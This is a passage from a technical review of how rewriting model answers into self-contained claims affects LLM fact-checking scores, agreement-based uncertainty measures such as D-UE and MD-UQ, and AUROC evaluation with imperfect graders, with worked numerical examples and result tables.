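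The rise seems to contradict *Molecular Facts*, where the checker accepted fewer claims after expansion. The main difference is the evidence the checker received. Gunjal and Durrett gave it pages about several people with the same name, so a short claim could match the wrong person's page. Wanner and colleagues gave it only the right person's page.

The kind of context the extender adds matters too. In the VeriFact study by Liu and colleagues, completing claims also led to fewer acceptances, but the missing context was often a condition. Adding a condition changes a claim's meaning, while adding a name usually just clarifies it.

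### Removing repeated facts

The last column of the table shows how much of the rise comes from repetition. Suppose a biography has ten sentences and 20 claims, half of them supported. If the extender adds "an American filmmaker" to every sentence and the splitter extracts it each time, the score rises from 10/20 (50%) to 20/30 (67%), although the biography contains no new information.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could score over 80% without saying anything substantial. Repeating "Biden is a human" ten times, for instance, gives a perfect score. Their remedy, CORE, selects a subset of the claims before grading. If wᵢ is the weight of claim i, and xᵢ is 1 for a selected claim and 0 otherwise, CORE solves

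**maximize Σ wᵢxᵢ, with xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or the reverse**

CORE also limits the share of selected claims that don't follow from their source sentence. With equal weights, it selects as many claims as it can. It can instead give obvious claims a weight close to zero by weighting each claim by −log P, where P is the claim's estimated probability given trivial facts such as "this is a person".

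"Michael Collins was a pilot" follows from "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission", so CORE can keep only one. It might keep either if the weights are equal, but with the other weights it keeps the second because it is more informative.

When Wanner and colleagues applied CORE, it removed about half the claims, but the score difference between split claims and claims expanded after splitting shrank only from 13.0 to 11.2 points, so repetition explains little of the rise. Repetition matters more when expansion comes before splitting, where CORE lowered the score by almost 4 points. CORE still missed some repeats, keeping several claims that amounted to "Dr. Dre was a rapper" because their wording differed slightly.

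### Whether the changed verdicts are corrections

In the joint method's pairs, expansion changed about 19% of the verdicts. About 16% of all claims went from rejected to accepted, and about 3% went from accepted to rejected.

Nearly half of the newly accepted claims had a pronoun replaced. Wanner and colleagues attribute their acceptance to clearer identification of the person. But the grader already had the name in its prompt and read only that person's page, so a stronger grader might have understood "she" without the replacement.

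Other verdicts changed because of added details, with mixed results:

| Short claim | Addition | Verdict | Effect of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor | The sitcom was "The Matt Payne Show" | Accepted, then rejected | Exposes an error, because Perry was not in that show |
| He began his wrestling career | Fuerza Guerrera's real name, given incorrectly | Accepted, then rejected | Makes a true claim fail |
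| Prince Daniel is a member of the Swedish royal family | He is a sibling of Prince Carl Philip | Rejected, then accepted | Gets a true claim accepted with a false detail |

Wanner and colleagues present the last case as a successful clarification. The short claim is true, but the grader accepted a clarified version that is false, because Daniel is Carl Philip's brother-in-law.

An annotator reviewed 100 changed verdicts by hand to check whether the changes were corrections. The annotator saw the evidence and both versions of each claim, but not the grader's verdicts, and agreed with 16% of the verdicts on short claims and 77% of those on expanded claims. The annotator also judged that 54% of the short claims had enough information to be assessed, compared with 88% of the expanded ones.

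This is good evidence that most of the changed verdicts in the sample were corrections. However, all 100 came from LFQA, not the biographies, where the score rose more. Wanner and colleagues do not report the two directions of change separately, so we can't tell from the labels how many new acceptances were mistakes. The sample also contains only changed verdicts, so it excludes claims that the grader misjudged both times. Part of the low agreement on short claims may also come from claims the annotator could not judge, rather than wrong rejections.

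### Two causes of the same rise

An average score can rise by the same amount whether grading has become more accurate or more lenient. Suppose half the claims are true and the grader starts with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Expansion could raise the share accepted from 32.5% to 48.5% in two ways:

- The true-positive rate rises to 85% and the false-positive rate to 12%. The grader's accuracy improves from 77.5% to 86.5%.
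- The true-positive rate rises to 65% and the false-positive rate to 32%. Accuracy falls to 66.5%.

The two cases look the same for one set of claims, but they differ across models that make different numbers of mistakes:

| Share of claims that are true | Accepted before expansion | Accepted after, rates of 85% and 12% | Accepted after, rates of 65% and 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.0% | 26.6% | 38.6% |
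| 50% | 32.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| 80% | 49.0% | 70.4% | 58.4% |

The most accurate models gain most if expansion mainly helps true claims, and the least accurate gain most if it mainly helps false ones. Wanner and colleagues report results for each model, so we can look for either pattern. The table shows four of the 12 models. The last column gives results for their own scoring method, DnDScore, which grades the short claim but also shows the grader the expanded version as context.

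| Biographies by | Short claims | Expanded claims | Short claims with context (DnDScore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.1% | 71.8% | 62.6% |
| InstructGPT | 40.1% | 57.0% | 53.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 32.4% | 46.5% | 46.0% |
| StableLM 7B | 13.8% | 17.8% | 25.3% |
| **Average of all 12** | **33.0%** | **46.0%** | **46.4%** |

Grading expanded claims raised GPT-4's score by 21 points and StableLM's by 4, with the other models in between. This looks like the first case, in which the true-positive rate rises most. With DnDScore, the average gain is almost the same, but every model gains between 11 and 16 points, regardless of its accuracy. If the grader's error rates are similar for all 12 models, its true-positive and false-positive rates rose by about the same amount. The grader would then accept more true claims and more false ones without getting better at telling them apart.

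A possible reason is that the DnDScore prompt tells the grader to answer "based on the given reference document and context", and the context usually repeats the claim. If the context says that Tarantino worked in 1930s cinema, a weak grader may accept "He worked in 1930s cinema" without checking the document. A safer prompt would tell the grader to use the context only to work out who and what the claim is about, and to judge the claim from the document alone.

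Another possible explanation is that some of StableLM's gain is deserved. Biographies by weak models contain more false details, so expansion makes more of their true claims fail, as it did with the wrestler. DnDScore is designed to prevent this, and it correctly accepted the short claim in that example. Deciding between these explanations would require human labels for both true and false claims, before and after expansion.

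### Keeping the claim separate from its context

Recent methods try to keep the context without rejecting a whole claim when only the context is wrong. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) divides a claim into a core statement and separate qualifiers. In "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", the core is the population figure, and the two qualifiers are the year and the exclusion. The checker receives the parts together and marks the ones that are wrong. If only the year is wrong, the claim gets two thirds of the credit instead of none.

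For 157 ChatGPT biographies, the method's scores differed from human scores by 8.2 percentage points, averaged over the five models used to run it. Giving each claim all or no credit raised the error to 9.6 points, and counting repeated parts separately raised it to 8.6. Both increases were modest, but they occurred with all five models.

TriQua did less well on short texts that came with their own evidence. With the larger of the two Qwen models shown in the main comparison, checking the whole text at once gave an F1 score of 86.2, compared with 85.9 for TriQua. With the smaller model, the scores were 87.6 and 83.5. TriQua rejected more supported texts because one rejected part was enough to reject the whole text. *AtomCite* (2026), a method for checking citations to pages in long documents, avoids this problem by not splitting claims. Adding a splitting step lowered its accuracy by 1.2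 to 1.8 points.

*Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) instead builds up a claim in steps. For example, its method extracts two claims from a sentence saying that the enoki mushroom grows in northern China. The first is that it grows in China, and the second is that it grows in northern China. If the evidence supports only the first, the error must be in the word "northern".

Rykov and colleagues also measured the effect of replacing pronouns before extraction. Across six tests, the change ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.1. The gains came in datasets where sentences often depended on earlier ones. Where most sentences already named their subjects, there was less to gain, and the program sometimes inserted the wrong name. They therefore leave this step optional.

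Another option is to leave the short claims unchanged and give the extra context to the step that selects the evidence. *The Warrant Gap* does this by scoring each piece of evidence again, this time against the full original claim. No model rewrites the short claims, so none can add a false detail to them.

Other evaluators now add more than names. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) used a small Llama model to split 170 responses into claims and restore missing times, causes, comparisons and presuppositions. Each kind of addition can prevent a misreading but also gives the model another chance to change the claim. To address both risks, the prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* includes checks that the claim has sufficient qualifiers and that it contains nothing absent from the question, context or sentence.

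How much context to add depends largely on where the fact-checker will look. If a claim is about a person and the fact-checker reads only that person's page, replacing the pronoun with the name is usually enough. If it searches the web, the claim also needs a detail that distinguishes the person from others with the same name, preferably one that most documents about the person mention. An extender should keep conditions such as "if demand for gold jewellery disappears", even if few documents mention them and the claim becomes harder to support, because they are part of what the answer asserts.

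## How expansion changes measured uncertainty

Expansion changes an agreement-based uncertainty score by making a model's sampled answers look more or less alike. The score is based only on comparing those answers with one another, whereas a fact-checker compares each claim with outside evidence.

### How disagreement becomes a score

Twenty sampled answers form 190 pairs. An NLI model tests each pair in both directions, and the measure combines the 380 comparisons into one number.

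The simplest way to combine them is to count the groups of matching answers, as NumSet does. Other measures, several of them proposed by Lin and colleagues, treat the answers as a graph, in which each answer is a point and each pair has a link weighted by their similarity. Degree adds up the weights of the links. EigV uses eigenvalues, which are numbers calculated from the table of weights, to show how close the graph is to splitting into separate pieces.

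Most graph measures ignore the direction of entailment. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes the usual calculation, which averages the probabilities for the two directions. If "1 October 1998" entails "1998" with a probability of 0.9 and the reverse probability is 0.1, the link between them gets a weight of 0.5.

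Fragments get low similarity scores even when the answers agree. Hoche and colleagues ran an NLI model on 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital, and found an average similarity of 0.29. *Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models through Multi-Dimensional Responses* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarity of 0.015 between "These three became heroes" and a list of the three students' names. A model that gives the same answer every time, but in different forms, can therefore get almost the same uncertainty score as one that gives a different answer every time.

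### The directed entailment graph

Da and colleagues argue that averaging the two directions throws away information. Their measure, D-UE (Directed Uncertainty Evaluation), keeps both. After expanding the n sampled answers, a program calculates the score in five steps:

1. An NLI model estimates pᵢⱼ, the probability that answer i entails answer j, for every ordered pair.
2. The program calculates the word overlap Jᵢⱼ, which is the number of different words that the two answers share divided by the number of different words in both together.
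3. It adds the two to get the weight of the link from i to j: **wᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ + Jᵢⱼ**.
4. It divides each answer's weights by their total. The results are the probabilities of a random walk that moves from answer to answer and prefers strong links. If W is the table of weights and D contains the row totals, the random-walk Laplacian is **L = I − D⁻¹W**, where I is the identity matrix.
5. It finds the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of L and adds them up as **U = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ)**.

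The score is 1 if all the answers match perfectly and n if they have nothing in common. If two of three answers are identical and the third is unrelated, the score is 2. The score is thus a count of different answers, but it can be fractional.

When entailment is equally strong in both directions, L has the same eigenvalues as the Laplacian in EigV, so D-UE and EigV give the same score. For the two dates above, without word overlap, EigV's averaged weights give a score of 1.33 and D-UE's directed weights give 1.44. D-UE counts an exact date and its year as somewhat more different than EigV does. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a person would count them as the same answer.

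Directed weights can also produce complex eigenvalues, for which "the larger of 0 and 1 − λ" is undefined. Da and colleagues do not explain how they handle this case.

### A worked case with three answers

Suppose that each of three answers entails itself with a probability of 1 and each of the others with probability a. Without word overlap, the weights are:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
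|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer 1** | 1 | a | a |
| **Answer 2** | a | 1 | a |
| **Answer 3** | a | a | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1 + 2a. One eigenvalue of the Laplacian is 0, and the other two are both 3a/(1 + 2a), so the score is

**U = 1 + 2 × (1 − a)/(1 + 2a) = 3/(1 + 2a)**

The value of *a* might be 0.05 when the answers are fragments that the NLI model cannot match, and might rise to 0.80 if expansion turns them into full sentences that it can match.

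| Mutual entailment | Eigenvalues | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0, 0.136, 0.136 | 1 + 0.864 + 0.864 = 2.73 |
| 0.80 | 0, 0.923, 0.923 | 1 + 0.077 + 0.077 = 1.15 |

The score falls from nearly three different answers to nearly one, although the model under test has done nothing differently.

### When a lower score helps

A lower uncertainty score is useful only if it helps separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC depends on the order of the scores, so subtracting the same amount from all of them would not change it. The scores have to fall more for correct answers than for wrong ones.

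Suppose a model gives several answers to each of two questions, answering the first correctly in fragments and the second wrongly in full sentences. Before expansion, mutual entailment is 0.05 for the correct answers and 0.30 for the wrong ones. The table shows two possible effects of expansion, calculated with the same formula.

| | Score for the correct answers | Score for the wrong answers | Order |
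|---|---|---|---|
| Before expansion | 2.73 | 1.88 | Wrong |
| Entailment rises to 0.80 for the correct answers and 0.35 for the wrong ones | 1.15 | 1.76 | Right |
| Entailment rises to 0.80 for the correct answers and 0.85 for the wrong ones | 1.15 | 1.11 | Wrong |

Both scores fall in both cases, but only in the first does the measure now identify the wrong answers.

The second case can occur even when the extender makes no mistake, because wrong answers can also agree with each other. For example, every sample might name Madrid as the capital of France. Expansion is most useful when a model's correct answers agree and its wrong ones vary.

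Published averages do not show which case is more common. Chen and colleagues measured the mean NLI similarity between sampled answers before and after a similar expansion. It rose from 0.54 to 0.57 on CoQA, from 0.52 to 0.61 on TriviaQA, and from 0.18 to 0.33 on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. They take the increase as a sign that expansion brings out factual consistency. But they don't separate correct answers from wrong ones, so the wrong answers may have become more alike too.

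### Contradictory answers in the same words

Expansion raises both word overlap and F1 scores because even contradictory answers then share the question's words. "Paris" and "Lyon" share no words, so their overlap is 0. "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Lyon" share five of the seven different words they contain, so their overlap is 5/7, or 0.71. Two sentences that agree can overlap less than these do. "Paris is France's capital" shares three of seven words with "The capital of France is Paris", an overlap of 0.43.

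Full sentences also have the advantage that they can contradict each other, whereas bare names like "Paris" and "Lyon" cannot, because they aren't statements. The two expanded sentences cannot both be true, so a good NLI model should put nearly all the probability on contradiction and almost none on entailment.

D-UE gains little from this, because its weights leave out the contradiction probability. A clear contradiction can only reduce the entailment probability, which was already low, while word overlap adds up to 1 to the weight. Suppose three samples name Paris, Lyon and Nice, and expansion lowers their mutual entailment from 0.05 to 0.01:

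| Three samples | Score from entailment alone | Score with word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Three different cities, bare names | 2.73 | 2.86 |
| Three different cities, full sentences | 2.94 | 1.74 |
| The same city, identical full sentences | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With entailment alone, expansion correctly raises the score for the contradictory answers. With word overlap added, the score falls by more than 1. It remains higher than the score for identical answers, so this example is still ranked correctly, but the gap is smaller.

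The size of the effect depends on the length of the question. If the expanded answers share 18 words and differ in one, their overlap is 0.90 and the score for three contradictory samples falls to 1.57. A model that contradicts itself about a long question would then look more certain than one that contradicts itself about a short question. It would also look more certain than a model whose three answers agree but would score 1.88 because their overlap and entailment probability are each only 0.30.

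Da and colleagues did not test D-UE without the word-overlap term. The nearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who replaced the NLI model in their own method with word overlap. Performance improved on CoQA, where the answers are simple, and got worse on NQ-Open.

Shared wording is an even bigger problem for measures that compare embeddings. Hoche and colleagues took correct full-sentence answers and changed only the key fact. A general sentence encoder still gave the contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91. For pairs with the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital." and "Madrid is the capital.", the similarity between a language model's internal states was 0.87. Expanding every sample into the same sentence pattern would produce more pairs like these.

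Measures that use the contradiction probability should benefit more from full sentences. NumSet, for example, puts two answers in one group if entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions. If the answers are bare names, both probabilities may be tiny, and a small difference between them then decides the result. When conflicting answers are written as full sentences, contradiction should be clearly more probable than entailment.

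### Results on three question sets

Da and colleagues tested their method on CoQA, on 9,960 questions from TriviaQA and on 3,024 from NLQuAD, a set of questions with long answers. Llama-2-13B answered the questions from all three datasets, and GPT-3.5 also answered those from CoQA. GPT-3.5 graded the answers.

The results tables compare each existing measure with the average of that measure and D-UE, but do not include D-UE on its own. Because the measures have different scales, the program converts each to standard deviations from its mean over all the questions before averaging. The next table shows the best of the 11 existing measures, the best of the 11 averages, and NumSet, one of the weakest measures, which gained the most in five of the six rows.

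| Questions and model | Metric | Best existing measure | Best average with D-UE | NumSet | NumSet averaged with D-UE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.677 | 0.681 | 0.510 | 0.666 |
| CoQA, GPT-3.5 | AUARC | 0.537 | 0.563 | 0.425 | 0.561 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-2 | AUROC | 0.973 | 0.966 | 0.848 | 0.942 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-2 | AUARC | 0.852 | 0.849 | 0.746 | 0.836 |
| NLQuAD, Llama-2 | AUROC | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.556 | 0.912 |
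| NLQuAD, Llama-2 | AUARC | 0.537 | 0.528 | 0.353 | 0.468 |

With GPT-3.5 on CoQA, adding D-UE improved all 22 results. Da and colleagues also report improvements for every measure with Llama-2 on CoQA, but only in charts. On TriviaQA and NLQuAD, D-UE improved 37 of 44 results and made the other seven worse. Three of those seven were on TriviaQA, in the entailment-based Degree and EigV measures, and four were on NLQuAD, in measures that count shared words.

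The losses matter because the strongest measures were among those that got worse with D-UE. On both TriviaQA and NLQuAD, an existing measure without D-UE had the best AUROC and the best AUARC. Adding D-UE to Degree with entailment lowered its AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.973 to 0.965.

NumSet's large gains are weak evidence that either the graph or expansion helps, because averaging a poor measure with any good one should improve it. On NLQuAD, NumSet's AUROC of 0.556 was close to chance, while EigV with entailment reached 0.967 without expansion. Averaging NumSet with EigV might have helped as much as averaging it with D-UE, but Da and colleagues did not try this.

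### How much of the gain comes from expansion

The main tables compare the existing measure, which uses raw answers, with one that adds expanded answers, directed links, word overlap and a second score to average with. Because all of these differ at once, the tables can't show what expansion contributed.

Da and colleagues tried to separate the effect of expansion from that of the directed graph for three of the existing measures, and show the results in a chart. According to the paper's text, NumSet improved when the answers were expanded, but the directed graph contributed more. However, the text describes the chart's middle bar as NumSet with expanded answers, while the caption describes it as NumSet plus the directed graph without expansion. If the text is correct, the difference between the first and second bars is the effect of expansion. If the caption is correct, that difference is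 the effect of the graph, and the difference between the second and third bars is the effect of expansion.

The other direct evidence is the case study of the heroes question, with 20 answers from Llama-2-13B. A map of the changes in entailment probability shows increases for incomplete answers such as "These three", but also some decreases. The case study shows that expansion can reveal missed agreements. But it covers only one question, chosen as an illustration, and most of the answers shown contain the right number or name the right people, so it can't show what expansion does to a set of wrong answers.

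Da and colleagues claim that raw answers lower the true-positive rate and raise the false-negative rate, but they give no figures with or without expansion. Measuring these rates would require an uncertainty threshold for accepting or rejecting answers and a count of the correct answers on each side of it. The paper contains neither. A claim about false positives would need the same count for wrong answers.

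### A follow-up that kept the expansion step

Chen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on D-UE, kept the expansion step in a new method, MD-UQ. They prompt a language model to extract the factual claims from an answer as standalone statements and to include only information relevant to the question. Unlike D-UE's extraction prompt, theirs includes the question from the start.

The MD-UQ paper criticizes D-UE for ignoring how much the expanded answers repeat the raw ones. MD-UQ keeps both versions. It builds one table of similarities for the raw answers and another for the expanded ones, stacks them, and tests how well a few simple patterns can reproduce the stack. A few patterns are enough when the answers agree, but the reproduction has larger errors when they disagree. The sum of these errors is the uncertainty score.

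Expansion could mislead in one of the paper's examples, a CoQA conversation where the question is "What was in it" and the answer is "a note, a reply to". Chen and colleagues warn that the extraction step might treat this answer as two things. Keeping the raw answer limits the effect of such mistakes because the score no longer depends on the expanded version alone.

The study also tests D-UE better than the original paper did, because it reports D-UE as a separate measure. It covers five models and three question sets, including HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The table gives the mean AUROC for each set across the five models.

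| Measure | CoQA | HotpotQA | NQ-Open | All 15 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigV, raw answers | 0.673 | 0.600 | 0.715 | 0.663 |
| Eccentricity, raw answers | 0.672 | 0.603 | 0.724 | 0.666 |
| D-UE | 0.676 | 0.603 | 0.719 | 0.666 |
| MD-UQ, sum version | 0.685 | 0.619 | 0.728 | 0.677 |

All the measures here use entailment. Eccentricity, another graph measure from Lin and colleagues, is based on how far the answers lie from their centre. D-UE did better than EigV in 13 of the 15 tests, but only by 0.003 on average, and it was level with eccentricity. Expansion and the directed graph together therefore made little difference in these tests. The comparison doesn't separate their effects, so one could have helped while the other hurt.

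MD-UQ did about 0.01 better than D-UE on average. Chen and colleagues also ran MD-UQ on only the raw answers and on only the expanded ones, and report that using both worked better than using either alone. This comparison is the closest a later study came to testing the expansion step. They show the results in a chart and do not say in the text which of the two did better alone.

The two papers also disagree about how well the older measures work. For Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA, Da and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.973 for Degree with entailment, while Chen and colleagues report 0.840. They used different models to grade the answers, which may explain part of the gap. The gap is far larger than any improvement that expansion and the graph made to a strong measure.

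### Comparisons and alternatives from 2026

Large comparisons from 2026 have not settled whether expansion helps. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists both D-UE and MD-UQ, but neither is among the 16 methods it tested on models that answered without showing their reasoning. Degree and EigV ranked best in that test when results were averaged over seven metrics and four small open models. Wang and Zhang's survey includes EigV, Degree and MD-UQ but not D-UE. In their tests, no method was best in every setting.

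Hoche and colleagues improved the comparison without rewriting the answers. They trained a small model that converts the question and one answer together into an embedding. From sets of three sampled answers, two correct and one wrong, the model learns to place the correct ones close together and the wrong one further away, whether they are fragments or full sentences. Using it in existing uncertainty measures improved 120 of 126 results, and the best combination reached a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. The model runs only once per answer, so 20 samples take 20 runs instead of 380.

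Those gains are much larger than the differences between D-UE and older graph measures, although the studies used different models and questions. The gains support the idea behind expansion, that poor comparisons limit uncertainty measures, but they also suggest that a better comparison may make expansion unnecessary. Hoche and colleagues did not test expanded answers, so expansion and a better comparison might still work well together.

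Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, which appeared in 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference, also use directed entailment, but they treat it differently from Da and colleagues. Their measure, LGU (Logical Graph Uncertainty), first groups answers that entail each other. If one group entails another, such as an exact date and its year, the measure counts the general answer as support for the more specific one. It then calculates the entropy of the most specific answers and increases it if they contradict each other:

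**LGU = (1 + share of contradictory pairs) × entropy**

Suppose six of ten samples are "1998" and four are "1 October 1998". Semantic entropy treats these as two different answers and gives a score of 0.67. LGU finds one specific answer and gives 0. If instead four samples are "1998", three are "1 October 1998" and three are "2 October 1998", the two exact dates each get half the support. Their entropy is 0.69, and the contradiction between them doubles the score to 1.39.

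Expansion keeps semantic entropy from being misleadingly high when answers differ only in detail. But a score of 0 may understate the uncertainty if the grader requires the exact date, because only four of the first ten samples gave it.

Dong and colleagues found one-way entailment in the samples for 64% of questions on TriviaQA and 93% on SQuAD, averaged over eight models. This supports Da and colleagues' view that the direction of entailment is worth keeping. With Falcon-7B-instruct on a version of Natural Questions, AUROC rose from 0.681 with semantic entropy to 0.752 with LGU. The improvement was smaller on TriviaQA, from 0.824 to 0.849, and Dong and colleagues consider it within the margin of error.

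LGU has no expansion step and relies on an ordinary NLI model, so it could still miss the link between a fragment and a full sentence. Expansion could help by turning "1964" and "the 1960s" into statements that an NLI model can compare. But the extender would have to preserve each answer's level of detail exactly, because LGU credits the most specific answer with the support of all the others. If the extender added a day and month to one answer, LGU could count every sample that gave only the year as support for that answer.

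Expansion cannot help when the samples are wrong in the same way. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small model whose sampled answers to a mathematics question all agreed on a wrong result. Comparing the answers' meanings gave a low uncertainty estimate, but the model's internal state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. Expanding the answers could not recover that signal.

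### Long answers

D-UE gives one score to all the sampled answers to a question. That is enough for a short answer, but a long one can contain both reliable and doubtful claims. D-UE extracts the claims but rejoins them before comparing the answers, so it cannot show which claim is in doubt.

*Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (2024) instead builds a graph that links each claim to the sampled answers that entail it. The simplest measure counts a claim's links, so a claim entailed by nine of ten answers gets more confidence than one entailed by two. Other measures also depend on the claim's position in the rest of the graph.

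*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* compares these graph measures with a simpler one. If s is a claim from the answer under test and y₁, …, yₘ are m other sampled answers, then

**confidence in s = average probability that yⱼ entails s**

In the study, five models each wrote an answer and ten further samples for every prompt. Half of the test was biographies, and half was facts about science and geography. The table shows the highest AUROC that each type of measure reached for claims by two of the models.

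| Measure | Biographies, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Biographies, GPT-4o | Science and geography, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Science and geography, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment of the claim by other samples | 0.794 | 0.724 | 0.671 | 0.703 |
| Graph of claims and answers | 0.800 | 0.727 | 0.673 | 0.704 |
| Repeated answers to a question about the claim | 0.654 | 0.618 | 0.590 | 0.555 |

The simple measure was best or within 0.01 of the best in all ten combinations of model and topic. More elaborate graphs added little, as in the comparison of D-UE with EigV. Claim scores can also improve an answer. When a program removed the less certain half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%.

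The last row of the table shows what can go wrong when a program rewrites a claim as a question, roughly the reverse of expansion. "Katherine Ryan was an actor" could become "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model that knows her career well may give a different correct answer each time, which the measure would count as disagreement. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this but gives away the answer.

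The study cites D-UE as a method that scores whole answers and does not compare expanded claims with unexpanded ones. Expansion should still affect measured uncertainty, as it affects fact-checking. A sample about a different prize or person could support a claim that has too little context. A needless detail could make a correct claim look uncertain, because samples that leave it out would no longer entail the claim.

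## Which version of an answer to grade when testing an uncertainty measure

Uncertainty has no ground truth, as *Position* (2026) points out, so testing an uncertainty measure depends on answers labelled correct or wrong. Once an extender rewrites an answer, there are two versions to label, and a grader may accept one and reject the other.

### What each label measures

A label on the raw answer records whether the model under test was right, while a label on the expanded answer also depends on what the extender added. In the heroes example, a strict grader would reject the list of three names but accept the expanded version, because the extender had counted them. The raw label is the relevant one when users see only the model's own answer, and the expanded label suits a system that shows them the expanded text.

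An evaluator may also grade the expanded text only to learn whether the raw answer was right, for example because an NLI model cannot interpret "Paris" alone. The expanded text's label is then an estimate of the raw answer's label, and the evaluator can check how good such estimates are by comparing them with human verdicts on the raw answers.

Expanding the samples does not require expanding the graded answer, because they can be different texts. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) graded one answer per question, generated without randomness, and estimated uncertainty from ten random samples. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) uses nearly the same procedure.

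### Changing labels and scores together

Suppose a model answers four questions, A to D, and gets only A and B right. Expanding the answers lowers all four uncertainty scores and also makes the grader accept the wrong answer to C.

| Question | Truth | Score, raw samples | Score, expanded samples | Label, raw answer | Label, expanded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 0.2 | 0.1 | Correct | Correct |
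| B | Correct | 0.6 | 0.5 | Correct | Correct |
| C | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.3 | Wrong | Correct |
| D | Wrong | 0.9 | 0.8 | Wrong | Wrong |

These scores and labels give four possible AUROCs:

| | Raw labels | Expanded labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores from raw samples** | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| **Scores from expanded samples** | 0.75 | 1.00 |

When an evaluator switches both the scores and the grades to the expanded answers, the AUROC rises from 0.75 to 1.00. The expanded scores put the answers in the same order as the raw ones, so the whole rise comes from the grader's mistake on C. An evaluator who changes both at once may miss this and conclude that expansion improved the uncertainty measure.

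Better labels can also lower the AUROC. If the grader had rejected the raw answer to B for being a fragment, only A would have counted as correct, and the AUROC would have been 1.00. Correcting that label would lower it to 0.75. A rise in AUROC therefore cannot show which set of labels is more accurate.

### Random and systematic label errors

Santilli and colleagues worked out how label errors affect AUROC. Let a be the share of accepted answers that are really correct, and b the share of rejected answers that are really wrong. (The paper calls a the true-positive rate, but it is a share of accepted answers, not of correct ones.) If the grader's errors do not depend on the uncertainty score, their formula simplifies to

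**measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)**

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.71, and one of 0.70 becomes 0.64. Both move towards 0.5, but the better measure still scores higher, unless chance variation in a small test reverses the order.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for a grader that flips each label with probability p: the measured AUROC is the true one times (1 − 2p), plus p. The two formulas agree when half the answers are correct. In that case, flipping 5% of the labels lowers an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.77. If 90% of the answers are correct, the first formula gives 0.70, because wrongly rejected answers make up about a third of all rejected ones. A grader with 95% accuracy can therefore lower the measured AUROC much more on an easy question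 set.

Grading errors that depend on the uncertainty score are worse, because they can change which measure has the higher AUROC. The measured AUROC is too high if the grader tends to accept wrong answers with low uncertainty, as it did with C, and too low if it tends to reject correct answers with low uncertainty. Because two measures give different scores to the same answers, the same grader can raise one measure's AUROC and lower the other's.

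### Length as a shared bias

To see whether this happens in practice, Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty measures with seven graders. Three graders count shared words, two compare embeddings, and two are judges. The judges are AlignScore, which was trained to check consistency, and a prompted 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Four small models answered questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", so the answers had roughly the form that expansion produces, but most reference answers were short.

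The human labels cover 450 answers by one of the models, 150 from each set except SQuAD. Four people compared each answer with the reference. Their instructions were to accept extra detail unless it introduced a contradiction.

The ranking of the uncertainty measures changed with the grader, partly because of answer length. One common measure multiplies the probabilities the model gave each token (a word or part of a word), so every extra token makes the answer look more uncertain. ROUGE-L F1, a grader that counts the words two texts share in the same order, gives lower scores to longer answers. A long correct answer then gets a high uncertainty score and a low grade, so the measure appears to have identified a wrong answer.

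Santilli and colleagues also tested answer length, in tokens or characters, as an uncertainty measure. Length was competitive with real measures when the grader counted words or compared embeddings, but ranked last when the grader was a judge. ROUGE-L recall, which measures only how much of the reference appears in the answer, agreed with people better than any other grader except the judges. The two judges and ROUGE-L recall also ranked the measures more consistently than the other graders did.

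*The Illusion of Progress* reports a large reversal of this kind. The table shows AUROCs for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, first with ROUGE-L F1 labels and then with labels from a GPT-4o-mini judge.

| Uncertainty measure | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Perplexity (based on average token probability) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

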